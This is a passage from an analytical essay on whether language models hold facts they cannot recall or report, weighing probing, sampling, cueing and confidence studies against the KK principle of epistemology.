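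K does not depend on how high the scores are. The probe scores every answer below 0.5, so taken at face value, its scores would mark all six as wrong. But P(True) is 98% for the right answer, "Volvo Buses", so the model accepts it, along with several wrong answers.

### The experiment

Gekhman and colleagues used questions about who wrote a book, who someone is married to, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They chose these because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They put about 1,700 questions to each of three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and sampled 1,000 answers per question. A larger model from another family graded the answers, and the researchers checked 1,080 of the grades by hand. For 64% of the questions, the samples did not include the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the candidate answers.

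The probe was a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. The researchers trained it on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. For each question, they gave it the right answer and a wrong one that the model had produced when sampled more randomly. If the wrong answers had come mostly from questions the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model could answer a question, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

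The probe had a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40% (for example, ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%) and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, even though none of the model's 1,000 samples was correct and the model had less than a 1% chance of generating the reference answer. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 9% for questions in which the model never generated the reference answer but the probe ranked it first, and does not explain the difference. The 1% condition can hardly account for it, since an answer with a probability of 1% or more would almost certainly appear in 1,000 samples. More likely, the 9% includes questions like the one about the B58, where the model produced "Volvo" but never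 "Volvo Buses".

All 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of questions, and the probe recovered the answer to only about one in eight of those questions. The study gives no reason to think that the model had the fact for the other seven in eight.

The probe also did not always give its highest score to a correct answer when the models produced one. The models answered 21.2% of questions correctly on average when they always generated the most probable token. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy to 23.7%, although the samples included a correct answer for about 44% of questions. Adding the reference answer to the candidates when it was missing from the samples raised accuracy to 32%.

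### Which gap bears on the KK principle

Of the three external scores, only P(True) is the model's own judgment of an answer. It was also the best external score in every setting, so the 40% is the gap between the probe and P(True). This gap bears on KK because it suggests that the model's hidden states contain information about an answer that the model does not use when asked whether the answer is correct.

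The gap between P(True) and the probability of generating an answer concerns recall. A model may recognise "Volvo Buses" as a good answer but almost never write it. This is clearest in Llama, which had more trouble producing right answers than judging them. Its P(True) came close to the probe, while its other two external scores were much further behind.

Even the gap between the probe and P(True) is only indirect evidence about second-order knowledge, because Gekhman and colleagues did not ask the models whether they knew the answer. Like AUROC, K does not detect the kind of underconfidence that would suggest a KK failure. A low K for P(True) means that the model is bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, which can be the case even if it accepts every right answer.

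Whether Gemma knows that Volvo Buses makes the B58 also depends on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues propose that believing an answer means being more confident in it than in its alternatives. By that definition, Gemma does not believe the fact, because it gives "BMW Group" the same score as "Volvo Buses". If knowledge requires belief, Gemma does not know it. A reliabilist may also deny that Gemma knows it, because the process that ranks all eight pairs correctly includes a classifier that the researchers built, and the model does not have that classifier when it answers a user.

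### Whether the probe supplies the judgment

A probe learns from examples that researchers have labelled, so its answers may come partly from that training rather than from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a test for this. One of its control tasks gives each word a random part of speech, so that "table" might count as a verb wherever it appears. Because the assignments are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, linear probes, like the one in *Inside-Out*, were more selective than more complex probes of similar accuracy.

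A probe in *Refit the Probe* (2026) easily passed a control test, reaching at least 99.97% accuracy on a parity task while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at about 50%. But control tasks can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting method scored 74% on a control task. By that measure it would be the least selective of the methods compared, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

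*Inside-Out* reports no control task, but Gekhman and colleagues did remove training questions that overlapped with the test set. This gives some protection against memorisation, because the probe could not simply have learned a test answer, such as who makes the B58, from its training data.

The probe could, however, have learned a general rule that has little to do with the model's knowledge. In the Volvo example, a rule that favoured answers sharing a word with the question would also rank all eight pairs correctly. The researchers excluded questions that contained the whole reference answer, but the Volvo question contained only half of it. A similar rule might pick out spouses who share a surname. The probe may also have learned to prefer tidy answers, because the correct training answers all matched the reference answer exactly, while the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling.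 A classifier that saw only the words of the question and answer would show how well such rules work, but the paper does not report one.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models to write conclusions to logic problems and tried to predict which conclusions were correct. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, gave an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe of the hidden states. Many wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, so they were easy to identify from the text alone. The name of a company or an author offers fewer such clues, so this result does not refute *Inside-Out*, but it shows why probes need to be compared with predictions based only on the text.

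Villuri and colleagues then removed the problem by supplying the conclusions and asking for a one-word verdict. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "YES" to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were wrong. A probe separated the right ones from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.76 for a measure of word overlap. Part of the probe's score came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since a probe used without the premises still reached 0.82.

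In another task, the probe could not rely on how plausible a statement sounded. The model read a list of an ant's moves on a grid and judged a statement about where the ant ended up. The false positions were the correct end points of other routes, so the statement alone gave no clue to whether it was true. On routes of four to six moves, the probe scored 0.58, only slightly better than chance. It should have done better if it could work out the answer by itself. On routes of two or three moves it scored 0.70, so the hidden states contained a partial answer that did not come from the statement's wording.

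### A judgment behind a bad threshold

The same experiments show that a yes-or-no answer can hide a model's judgment. Before Qwen3-0.6B answers, it computes a score for "YES" and a score for "NO". "YES" always scored higher, so the model always said yes, but the gap tended to be larger for correct conclusions than for incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.89. When Villuri and colleagues moved the cutoff for counting the gap as a yes, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Much of the model's apparent inability to tell valid reasoning from invalid therefore came from how its answers were elicited.

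The probe outperformed this difference in scores by 0.076 for the smallest model but by only 0.008 for a model with 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the model's output scores already contain most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge.

This explanation does not account for the gap in *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues computed P(True) from the model's preference between two letters, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". K depends only on how that preference ranks the answers, so a badly placed cutoff would not change K. The studies' results could differ partly because Villuri and colleagues used synthetic problems that contained everything the model needed, while Gekhman and colleagues asked for obscure facts.

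On ordinary trivia questions, a probe may do no better than P(True). In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 195 such questions and found an AUROC of 0.848 for a probe and 0.852 for P(True). These figures compare answers to different questions, though, so both signals could score higher by telling easy questions from hard ones, which would not raise K.

### Question difficulty as a rival explanation

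Many probes predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, often before the model has written anything. This is close to what P(IK) measures, and as with P(IK), the prediction may reflect only how hard the question is.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well Llama-3-8B's errors can be predicted from the questions alone. They gave the questions to a small text encoder, a program that turns text into lists of numbers, and trained a classifier on its output. The encoder had no access to Llama, yet the classifier reached an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. This is possible because some kinds of question are easier than others. A model that guesses between two options will be right about half the time, and models may do better on science than on history.

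On the dataset where the encoder did best, Llama's own hidden states gave 0.89, only 0.06 more than the encoder. Seo and colleagues then tested both on subject areas absent from training. The encoder fell to 0.58 and the hidden states to 0.70, so the gap doubled to about 0.13. Most of the original score came from the questions, but the hidden states also contained information specific to Llama.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes another shortcut. If a test mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training ended, a probe can succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The remedy is to add obscure questions about the past, which the model also gets wrong.

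Another way to remove the effect of difficulty is to compare models. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one model's hidden states to predict whether a different model would answer correctly. These probes did about as well as probes trained on the second model's own hidden states. But the two models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that predicted one model's success would usually predict the other's too. On factual questions that only one model answered correctly, each model's own hidden states predicted its success better. The advantage was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on two of the trivia datasets in a version of the test that included a larger model. There was no advantage in mathematics. On factual questions, the advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect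 if it came from trying to recall a fact.

This agrees with the modest self-knowledge that Kadavath and colleagues found. A model's hidden states contain some private information about whether it can answer a factual question, but much less than the reported accuracy of probes suggests.

Difficulty cannot explain the main result of *Inside-Out*, because K compares answers to one question at a time. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested a model that solves logic puzzles, comparing attempts both across puzzles and within the same puzzle. A probe read the hidden states during the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Across puzzles, it predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76, but on a second set of puzzles, the model's token probabilities and simple facts about the question did about as well. Between a right and a wrong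 attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, so it had detected more than difficulty. The hidden states may not have been necessary, however, since a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well.

### Whether the model uses the information

Even if a probe passes all these tests, the model may not use the information the probe reads. In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann describe empirical and conceptual obstacles to detecting what a model believes. One conceptual obstacle is that a belief normally guides what its owner says and does.

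A model's hidden states can encode both the correct answer and the wrong answer it gives. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to find the correct option and another to find the option the model would choose. The first probe was consistently more accurate than the model, and the second often predicted the model's choice with more than 90% accuracy. When the two probes disagree, the information about the correct option evidently did not determine the model's answer.

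Researchers can test whether information in a model's hidden states affects its answer by removing that information and running the model again. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), using Gemma-2-9B instructed to judge factual statements falsely. They split its hidden states into 16,384 features and ranked them once by how closely they matched a truth probe and once by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features on one list were also near the top of the other. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

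The features on both lists affect the answer, but they do not behave like stored facts that the model uses. In one test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, without making the model more accurate.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a more negative result for another model, Minerva-7B. On 25 prompts where the model suppressed the right word, removing the direction that a probe used to detect falsehood never restored the right word. Removing a direction tied to the false word restored the right word in 11. The probe had found a sign of the error but not its cause. *Refit the Probe* points out that when removing a single direction has no effect, that result is weak evidence by itself, because the model may carry the same information elsewhere in its hidden states.

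In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), most of the directions that separated true from false statements in a particular domain affected the model's answers. Strengthening them made the model more confident where it was already right but did not correct its wrong answers. This is roughly what we would expect if the directions help express knowledge the model can already use. It gives little support to the idea that they hold facts the model cannot reach.

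A probe may detect something other than truth. Tran trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, then applied it unchanged after the user asked the model to answer again. When the model repeated its mistake, the probe's score rose, by an average of 0.32 on questions it had not been trained on. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps. Llama-3-8B showed a similar rise, but four other models did not, so the effect may be limited to some models. It is still a reason for caution about *Inside-Out*, whose probe learned from answers that models generated by picking the most probable tokens. Such a probe could learn to detect which answer the model has settled on, but it must also detect something else, because it favoured some answers that the models never produced.

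Gekhman and colleagues did not alter the hidden states in this way, so it is unclear whether their models use the information the probe reads. If the information affects nothing the model does, it is only a trace, and the model does not know the fact. If the model uses it in other tasks, for instance to work out which other vehicles come from the same factory, but not when judging whether it knows the answer, the case for a KK failure is much stronger.

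### Recognising an answer that someone else supplies

The researchers put "Volvo Buses" on the list, so the probe only had to rank it above the alternatives, not generate it. Similarly, a person who cannot say who wrote a novel may still pick the author from four names, and most people would hesitate to say that she knew the answer all along.

The task in *Inside-Out* was harder than that. For questions about spouses, the samples averaged roughly 200 different answers per question, and the wrong ones tended to be plausible because they were the model's own mistakes. A probe is very unlikely to rank the right name above all of them by luck. Gekhman and colleagues also anticipated the objection that a probe might detect only that the model is unsure of an answer. Being able to rank the right company above every alternative is closer to knowing who makes the bus than knowing only that BMW is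 wrong.

K still falls short of what people usually mean by knowing a fact because, as Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge, it does not test related facts, such as whether a model that knows Paris is the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France. A case is a recall failure when P(True) favours the right answer, since the model itself then recognises it. If only the probe favours the right answer, neither the model's replies nor its judgments show any sign of the fact.

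Gekhman and colleagues compare the answers that models never generate with the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people cannot recall a word that they know. The comparison fits a failure of recall better than a failure of KK. Someone with a word on the tip of her tongue is usually sure that she knows it, so she has second-order knowledge but cannot produce the word. A model that never writes "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts differs from Radford's Jean, who produces the date but denies that he knows it.

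## Repeated sampling, reworded questions and cues

A probe can find an answer that the model is unable to use. Studies of a model's replies avoid this problem because the model wrote any right answer they find. In these studies, researchers ask the same question many times, reword or reverse it, let the model reason first, or supply the beginning of the answer.

### What a right answer among many replies is worth

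Suppose a model has no information about when Elizabeth I died and picks at random from 200 plausible years. It writes "1603" in about one reply out of 200, so the chance of seeing that year at least once in 1,000 replies is 1 − (199/200)¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. One right answer among 1,000 therefore doesn't show that the model knows the date. But the chance that this model writes "1603" in at least five replies out of eight is less than one in a billion, so a model that gives the right year most of the time is not guessing at random.

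A model that gives the correct answer every time could still be guessing systematically. If it answered "Paris" to every question about where something happened in France, it would always be right about events that took place in Paris, and rewording the question would not expose the habit. A better test would be to name the city and a few details and ask for the event. Researchers can also choose questions with so many possible answers that such a habit would rarely succeed.

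The absence of a right answer from the samples is also weak evidence that the model doesn't know it, since the probe in *Inside-Out* sometimes singled out a right answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples. Even consistent replies are evidence only of first-order knowledge. Testing whether a model knows that it knows requires asking it whether it knows the answer.

### Encoded facts and known facts

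Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, combined repeated sampling with several kinds of question about each fact. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested 13 models with and without reasoning (intermediate text that a model writes before its answer) and collected eight replies to every question. Another model graded the more than four million replies.

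The grade of a question q is the share of right answers among the replies that are clearly right or wrong:

g(q) = right answers ÷ (right answers + wrong answers)

Two questions test whether a model encodes the fact. One gives the model the Wikipedia passage up to where the answer appears and asks it to continue. The other gives the same passage but ends with a question. Both resemble the text the model probably learned the fact from, and the model has to respond without reasoning so it cannot work out the answer. Four more questions test knowledge without the passage. Two ask for the answer directly, in different wordings, and two reverse the question. Another four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

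The two definitions are:

- A model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for **at least one** of the two encoding questions.
- A model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for **all four** knowledge questions.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. The table shows invented results for a model that answers each question about this fact eight times.

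| Question | Tests | Right answers out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage about the band | Encoding | 3 |
| Read the passage, then name the bassist | Encoding | 7 |
| Name the bassist, formal wording | Knowledge | 8 |
| Name the bassist, casual wording | Knowledge | 7 |
| Name the band that Paterson formed, formal wording | Knowledge | 5 |
| Name the band that Paterson formed, casual wording | Knowledge | 4 |

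The model encodes the fact, because one encoding question scored above 0.5, but it does not know the fact, because the last question scored exactly 0.5. Its 48 replies therefore count as a recall failure. The same replies would count as knowledge if knowing the fact required success on only some of the questions, and as ignorance if encoding it required success on all of them.

Calderon and colleagues deliberately set a lower bar for encoding a fact than for knowing it. They argue that one success in a favourable context is enough to show that a model has stored a fact, whereas knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. This difference in standards itself creates a gap between the two measures. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question of either kind, independently of the others. It would encode 99% of facts, because it would fail both encoding questions only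 1% of the time, but it would know only 66%, because it would have to pass four questions (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Real results for questions about the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect. Even so, the difference between the two percentages does not measure how much harder it is to recall a fact than to store it.

The grade also leaves out replies in which the model declines to answer. If a model declined seven times and answered correctly once, the question's grade would be 1. By this definition, a model could know a fact while almost always refusing to state it. Such cases must be uncommon in WikiProfile, because fewer than 5% of replies were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and models were instructed to give only a short answer. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about abstention, but it is a good measure of what models can produce.

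### Five profiles of a fact

Calderon and colleagues sort facts into five profiles. In an encoding failure, the model neither encodes nor knows the fact. In a recall failure, it encodes the fact but does not know it, even with reasoning. In direct recall, it encodes the fact and knows it without reasoning. In recall with reasoning, it encodes the fact but knows it only after reasoning. In inference without encoding, it fails to reproduce the fact in the original passage but answers correctly after reasoning, perhaps by working the fact out from others or making an educated guess.

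The table shows the share of facts in each profile for four of the models tested. Two are Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. The other two are the largest and smallest of the four open Gemma 3 models from Google that the study tested.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
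| Recall failure | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Recall with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Direct recall | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. Without reasoning, however, Gemini encodes but fails to recall 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 34%. The smaller Gemma model mostly lacks the facts. The larger one encodes many more, but a bigger share of its errors comes from facts it encodes and cannot recall.

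GPT-5 can answer questions in one direction about most of the facts it fails to recall. Of the facts it encodes, it answers 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, where a fact counts only if it answers both wordings of the question. It answers about 65% in both directions, which implies that it answers about 92% in at least one. GPT-5 therefore knows about 65% of the facts it encodes if knowing a fact requires answering in both directions, and about 92% if either direction is enough. People do not usually require both of each other. Radford's Jean might give the right year for Elizabeth's death and still be unable to say which English monarch died in 1603, and few would conclude that he does not know when she died.

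The multiple-choice results suggest that the difficulty with reverse questions is mainly one of recall. When the models could choose from four answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. A model that had learned the connection in only one direction should have struggled with reverse questions even when it could choose from a list.

Rare facts show a similar pattern. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. The "some" and "all" in the definitions probably widen this difference as well, but they cannot create it, because a model equally good at rare and popular facts would show no gap on either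 measure.

None of the 104 comparisons between formal and casual wordings showed a significant difference in total success rate. However, a model that passed only the formal wording for some facts and only the casual wording for as many others would also show no difference. The result therefore does not rule out the kind of instability that Fierro and colleagues describe, where a model answers Berlin to one wording and Hamburg to another.

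None of the profiles is itself a KK failure, because Calderon and colleagues never asked the models whether they knew the answers. The best place to look for one is among the facts in direct recall. If a model can answer all four questions about a fact but denies in every format that it knows the fact, ignorance is unlikely to explain the denial.

### What reasoning recovers

Models trained to reason recovered between 40% and 65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly. This is surprising because the questions need no chain of inference, and a fact such as a bassist's name cannot be deduced.

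One explanation is that reasoning makes replies more varied, so a few are right by luck. If a model gives the same wrong answer eight times without reasoning and two right answers out of eight with it, its knowledge may be no better than before. Calderon and colleagues therefore measured how often models answered each question correctly. In models trained to reason, reasoning increased both the number of questions answered correctly at least once and the number answered correctly nearly every time. Greater variety could not have produced the second increase. Luck is a better explanation for most of the Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to. With reasoning, they answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer consistently.

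Reasoning could also help a model work out an answer from other facts. A model that has not stored where the band Oasis first played might recall that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at a club called the Boardwalk, and infer the answer. If this were the main reason for the gains, reasoning should also help with facts the model does not encode, but it recovered less than 20% of those. The comparison is not decisive, because a model that lacks one fact about a band may lack the related facts too. Still, the questions are simple, so it is more likely that reasoning usually helps the model retrieve a stored answer.

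In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and then had the model answer. Although this filler contained no information that could help, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit did not come merely from switching the model into its reasoning mode. This is direct evidence that the extra tokens helped by giving the model more computation before it had to answer. However, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse on the first set.

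Filler never matched real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning and removed any statement that gave the answer away. They then gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off, which recovered most of the gain. Related facts seem to make the answer easier to retrieve, much as a person may remember a name by thinking about where they heard it. But the model sometimes invented these facts, and its final answer was then more likely to be wrong.

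A model that fails to recall a fact even after reasoning may still be able to recall it. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models do not by default reason in the way that best retrieves their stored knowledge. Explicitly telling them to think step by step helped on factual questions, although they do not need this instruction in mathematics. Further training also improved their recall.

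These results make it harder to interpret a model that says "I don't know" at once but gives the right answer after reasoning. Its first reply may have been an accurate report of what it could produce at that moment. This would be a KK failure only if the model still denied knowing the answer after recalling it, or failed to recognize that a little reasoning would let it recall the answer. Calderon and colleagues raise a practical version of this problem. The strongest models need reasoning to recall between 10% and 20% of the facts, and reasoning takes a lot of computation, so a model has to judge when a quick answer is not enough.

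### Supplying the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's reply with only the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. This is like giving someone the first sound of a word they are struggling to remember.

They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions. They set aside questions whose answer is a single token, because the cue would be the whole answer. On the rest, the cue corrected 21.6% of errors in the smallest model and up to 48.6% in the others. It corrected more than 40% in 13 of the 16 models, including the largest. It also turned some right answers into wrong ones, but every model gained at least three times as many right answers as it lost.

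The first token matters so much because a model that has begun a wrong name will usually finish it. Of the errors that Llama 3.1 8B corrected when given the opening of the right answer, more than half needed only the first token.

The cue may give the answer away. Suppose the cue is the first token of "1603", the year Elizabeth died. If that token is "1", it reveals almost nothing, but if it is "160", only ten years are left, and a model that knew nothing more would be right one time in ten. For another example, Sok and colleagues note that someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could still guess Paris if told that its name begins with "P".

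A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, a plausible but wrong one lowered it by 7 to 15 points in the two models tested, and a general opening phrase made no real difference. These results show that the cue has to be correct to help, but they don't settle whether it helps by giving the answer away, because it would have to be correct in that case too.

A more useful check is to compare cues by how many answers begin with the same token. Sok and colleagues looked at questions for which the right first token was not among the model's own likely choices, and compared the cue with the best result from trying each of those choices. The cue did about 8 points better when only one answer in the set of questions began with the cued token, and 10 to 16 points better when between 2 and 20 answers did. If the cue helped only by identifying the answer, it should have helped most when the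 opening was unique.

### The crossed-cue control

The strongest test in the study swaps cues between questions. Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions whose answers are cities. If the answers are Paris and London, the model answers each question twice, once with the beginning of "Paris" and once with the beginning of "London". Because each cue is right for one question and wrong for the other, the swap cancels out the effects of particular tokens, such as "Leon", which a model may complete as "Leonardo" whatever the question.

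Before any cue, the model's probabilities for the two openings in each pair also differed by no more than a factor of about 2.7. The control used only questions for which the right opening was not among the model's likely choices. If the cue merely narrowed down the possible answers, the model should continue the wrong opening as confidently as the right one. The study measured this confidence by how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few tokens as it continued the answer.

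| Model | Questions | Changed its answer after the right cue | Changed its answer after the wrong cue | More confident after the right cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,332 | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,485 | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2,845 | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,760 | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The models abandoned their original answers about equally often after either cue, so a changed answer doesn't show that a model recognised the right opening. But they were more confident after the right cue on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The models must therefore have had some information about the right answer besides its type and the probability of its opening.

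How much the models knew is less clear. If a model either recognises the right opening or is equally likely to favour either one, a rate of 66.7% means that it recognised the opening on about a third of the questions, and a rate of 60% means a fifth. Even these estimates may be too high. A model could continue "Paris" more confidently just because its training text often mentioned Paris near the Olympics, without knowing which city hosted the Games in 1900.

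The models could rarely use this information to correct themselves. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B complete an answer from each of 36 possible first characters. When its original answer had begun with the wrong character, the model continued more confidently from the right character than from a typical alternative 83% of the time, but more confidently than from its own wrong character only 40% of the time. The 36 candidates included a correct answer for 64% of all questions, but choosing the candidate the model rated most probable raised accuracy only from 50% to 52%.

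Sok and colleagues also report that 77% of the Llama 3.1 8B errors that the cue corrected were on questions that the model answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts with reasoning, compared with 59% of all its errors. They treat one success in 16 as a sign that the model encodes the fact, and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues exclude reasoning from their encoding test and require more than half of the graded replies to be right. The overlap is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it seems, because a single success in 16 could easily be a lucky guess when a question has few plausible answers, and a cue would also help most with such questions.

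The crossed cues are better evidence that some of the errors are not simply due to ignorance. They do not show a KK failure, because the models gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer, and nobody asked them whether they knew the right ones.

### Knowing the word but not finding it

*On the Tip of the Tongue* is named after a familiar human experience that psychologists have studied experimentally since Roger Brown and David McNeill published their work on it in 1966. In the method described in *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026), participants read a definition and try to give the word. Sometimes they cannot produce it but feel that they know it, and they can often report something about it, such as its first letter. A hint often helps them find the word, and the first sound works best. One explanation is that the connection between the word's meaning and its sound is temporarily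 weak, although the person knows both.

Joseph Hart's 1965 study of the feeling of knowing concerns a related judgment about one's own knowledge. People who cannot recall an answer often predict that they would recognise it if they saw it. A researcher can check this prediction by giving them a list of answers to choose from.

Both states are the reverse of a KK failure, provided the person later recognises the word or answer. If she never learned it, she was wrong to believe she knew it, which violates negative introspection, not KK.

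A feeling of knowing can be mistaken because it may not come from the memory itself. In Asher Koriat's influential account, people infer that they know an answer from whatever comes to mind when they search for it. The feeling is stronger when more comes to mind and when it is more vivid. Someone who recalls a lot about Elizabeth's reign might feel sure they will remember the date of her death, even though they never learned it.

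### Whether models report such a state

To show that a model has a word on the tip of its tongue, a study would have to find that the model says it knows an answer, fails to produce it, and then recognises or completes it with help. The model would also have to claim to know answers it can recognise more often than answers it cannot, since otherwise it might be claiming to know everything.

Calderon and colleagues found models that recognised answers they could not produce, and Sok and colleagues found models that completed answers they could not start. Both groups compare this with human memory, but neither asked the models whether they felt close to an answer. Cárdenas Piepereit gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects and looked for cases where a model failed to name an object but matched the object's name to the right description. After a model read a description,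 its hidden states contained some information about the name, though the strength of the evidence depended on the method. Cárdenas Piepereit uses the tip-of-the-tongue state only as an analogy and says the study does not measure a feeling of knowing.

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models "Can you answer this question correctly?" before they answered. They call this judgment a "feeling of knowing" without claiming that a model feels anything. In their main test, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 672 of 1,000 trivia questions (67.2%). For about 224 of the 328 it got wrong (68.3%), its earlier response had been that it could answer correctly.

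Fu and colleagues count all of these as illusions because they compare the model's judgment only with whether its answer was correct. A person with a word on the tip of her tongue might also say she can answer and then fail, so some of the 224 cases could be similar. Researchers could test this by following each wrong answer with a first-token cue or a multiple-choice question. If this help worked more often after the model said yes than after it said no, the model's "yes" would contain information about answers it had but could not produce. None of these studies made that comparison, so there is no good evidence yet that models report a tip-of-the-tongue state.

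Another experiment by Fu and colleagues resembles Koriat's account. They let Qwen2.5-7B write part of a solution to a mathematics problem and then asked whether it could solve the problem. The more it had written, the closer its judgment came to a definite yes or no. However, they compared these judgments with the model's final yes or no, not with whether its solution was right, so the experiment doesn't show that the judgments became more accurate.

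The same studies of judgment also found errors that look like KK failures. On the trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B said it could not answer 12.2% of the questions it went on to get right (about 82). Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since the model answered each question only once. Fu and colleagues also used only one wording for the judgment.

Training a model on new facts can make such errors far more common. In a separate experiment, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B went from 35.4% to 45.7% correct after training on 5,000 other trivia questions, but it then reported that it could not answer 80% of the questions it got right. The AUROC of these reports fell from 0.724 to 0.519, almost chance, so they barely distinguished the questions it could answer from those it could not. Further training on the judgment alone raised the AUROC to 0.822 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 45.4%. The experiment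 does not show whether the model would have given the same reports if the question about its ability had been worded differently.

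## Stated confidence compared with internal signals

A model that denies knowing many of the answers it gets right may be bad at judging what it knows. Or it may judge this well but say "I know" only when it is very sure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, separates these two possibilities.

### Poor self-knowledge or mere caution

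The theory describes a model's decisions with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The response threshold is the minimum confidence at which the model answers instead of abstaining.

Suppose a model's confidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and with a mean of 1.5 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. If the model answers only when its confidence is above 0.75, it withholds 23% of its right answers. If the threshold is 2, it withholds 69%. The AUROC is 0.86 in both cases, because moving the threshold does not change how confidence ranks the answers. The last row of the table adds a model whose mean confidence in right answers is only 0.2.

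| Mean confidence in right answers | Threshold | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers given | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 23% | 23% | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 69% | 2% | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 69% | 24% | 0.56 |

The models in the last two rows withhold the same share of their right answers. The one with an AUROC of 0.86 is merely cautious, since it also withholds almost all of its wrong answers. The confidence of the one with an AUROC of 0.56 barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Only low sensitivity suggests that second-order knowledge is missing, and it does not establish a KK failure, because a model that is equally confident in all its answers also has low sensitivity.

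Researchers can estimate sensitivity from yes-or-no replies with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

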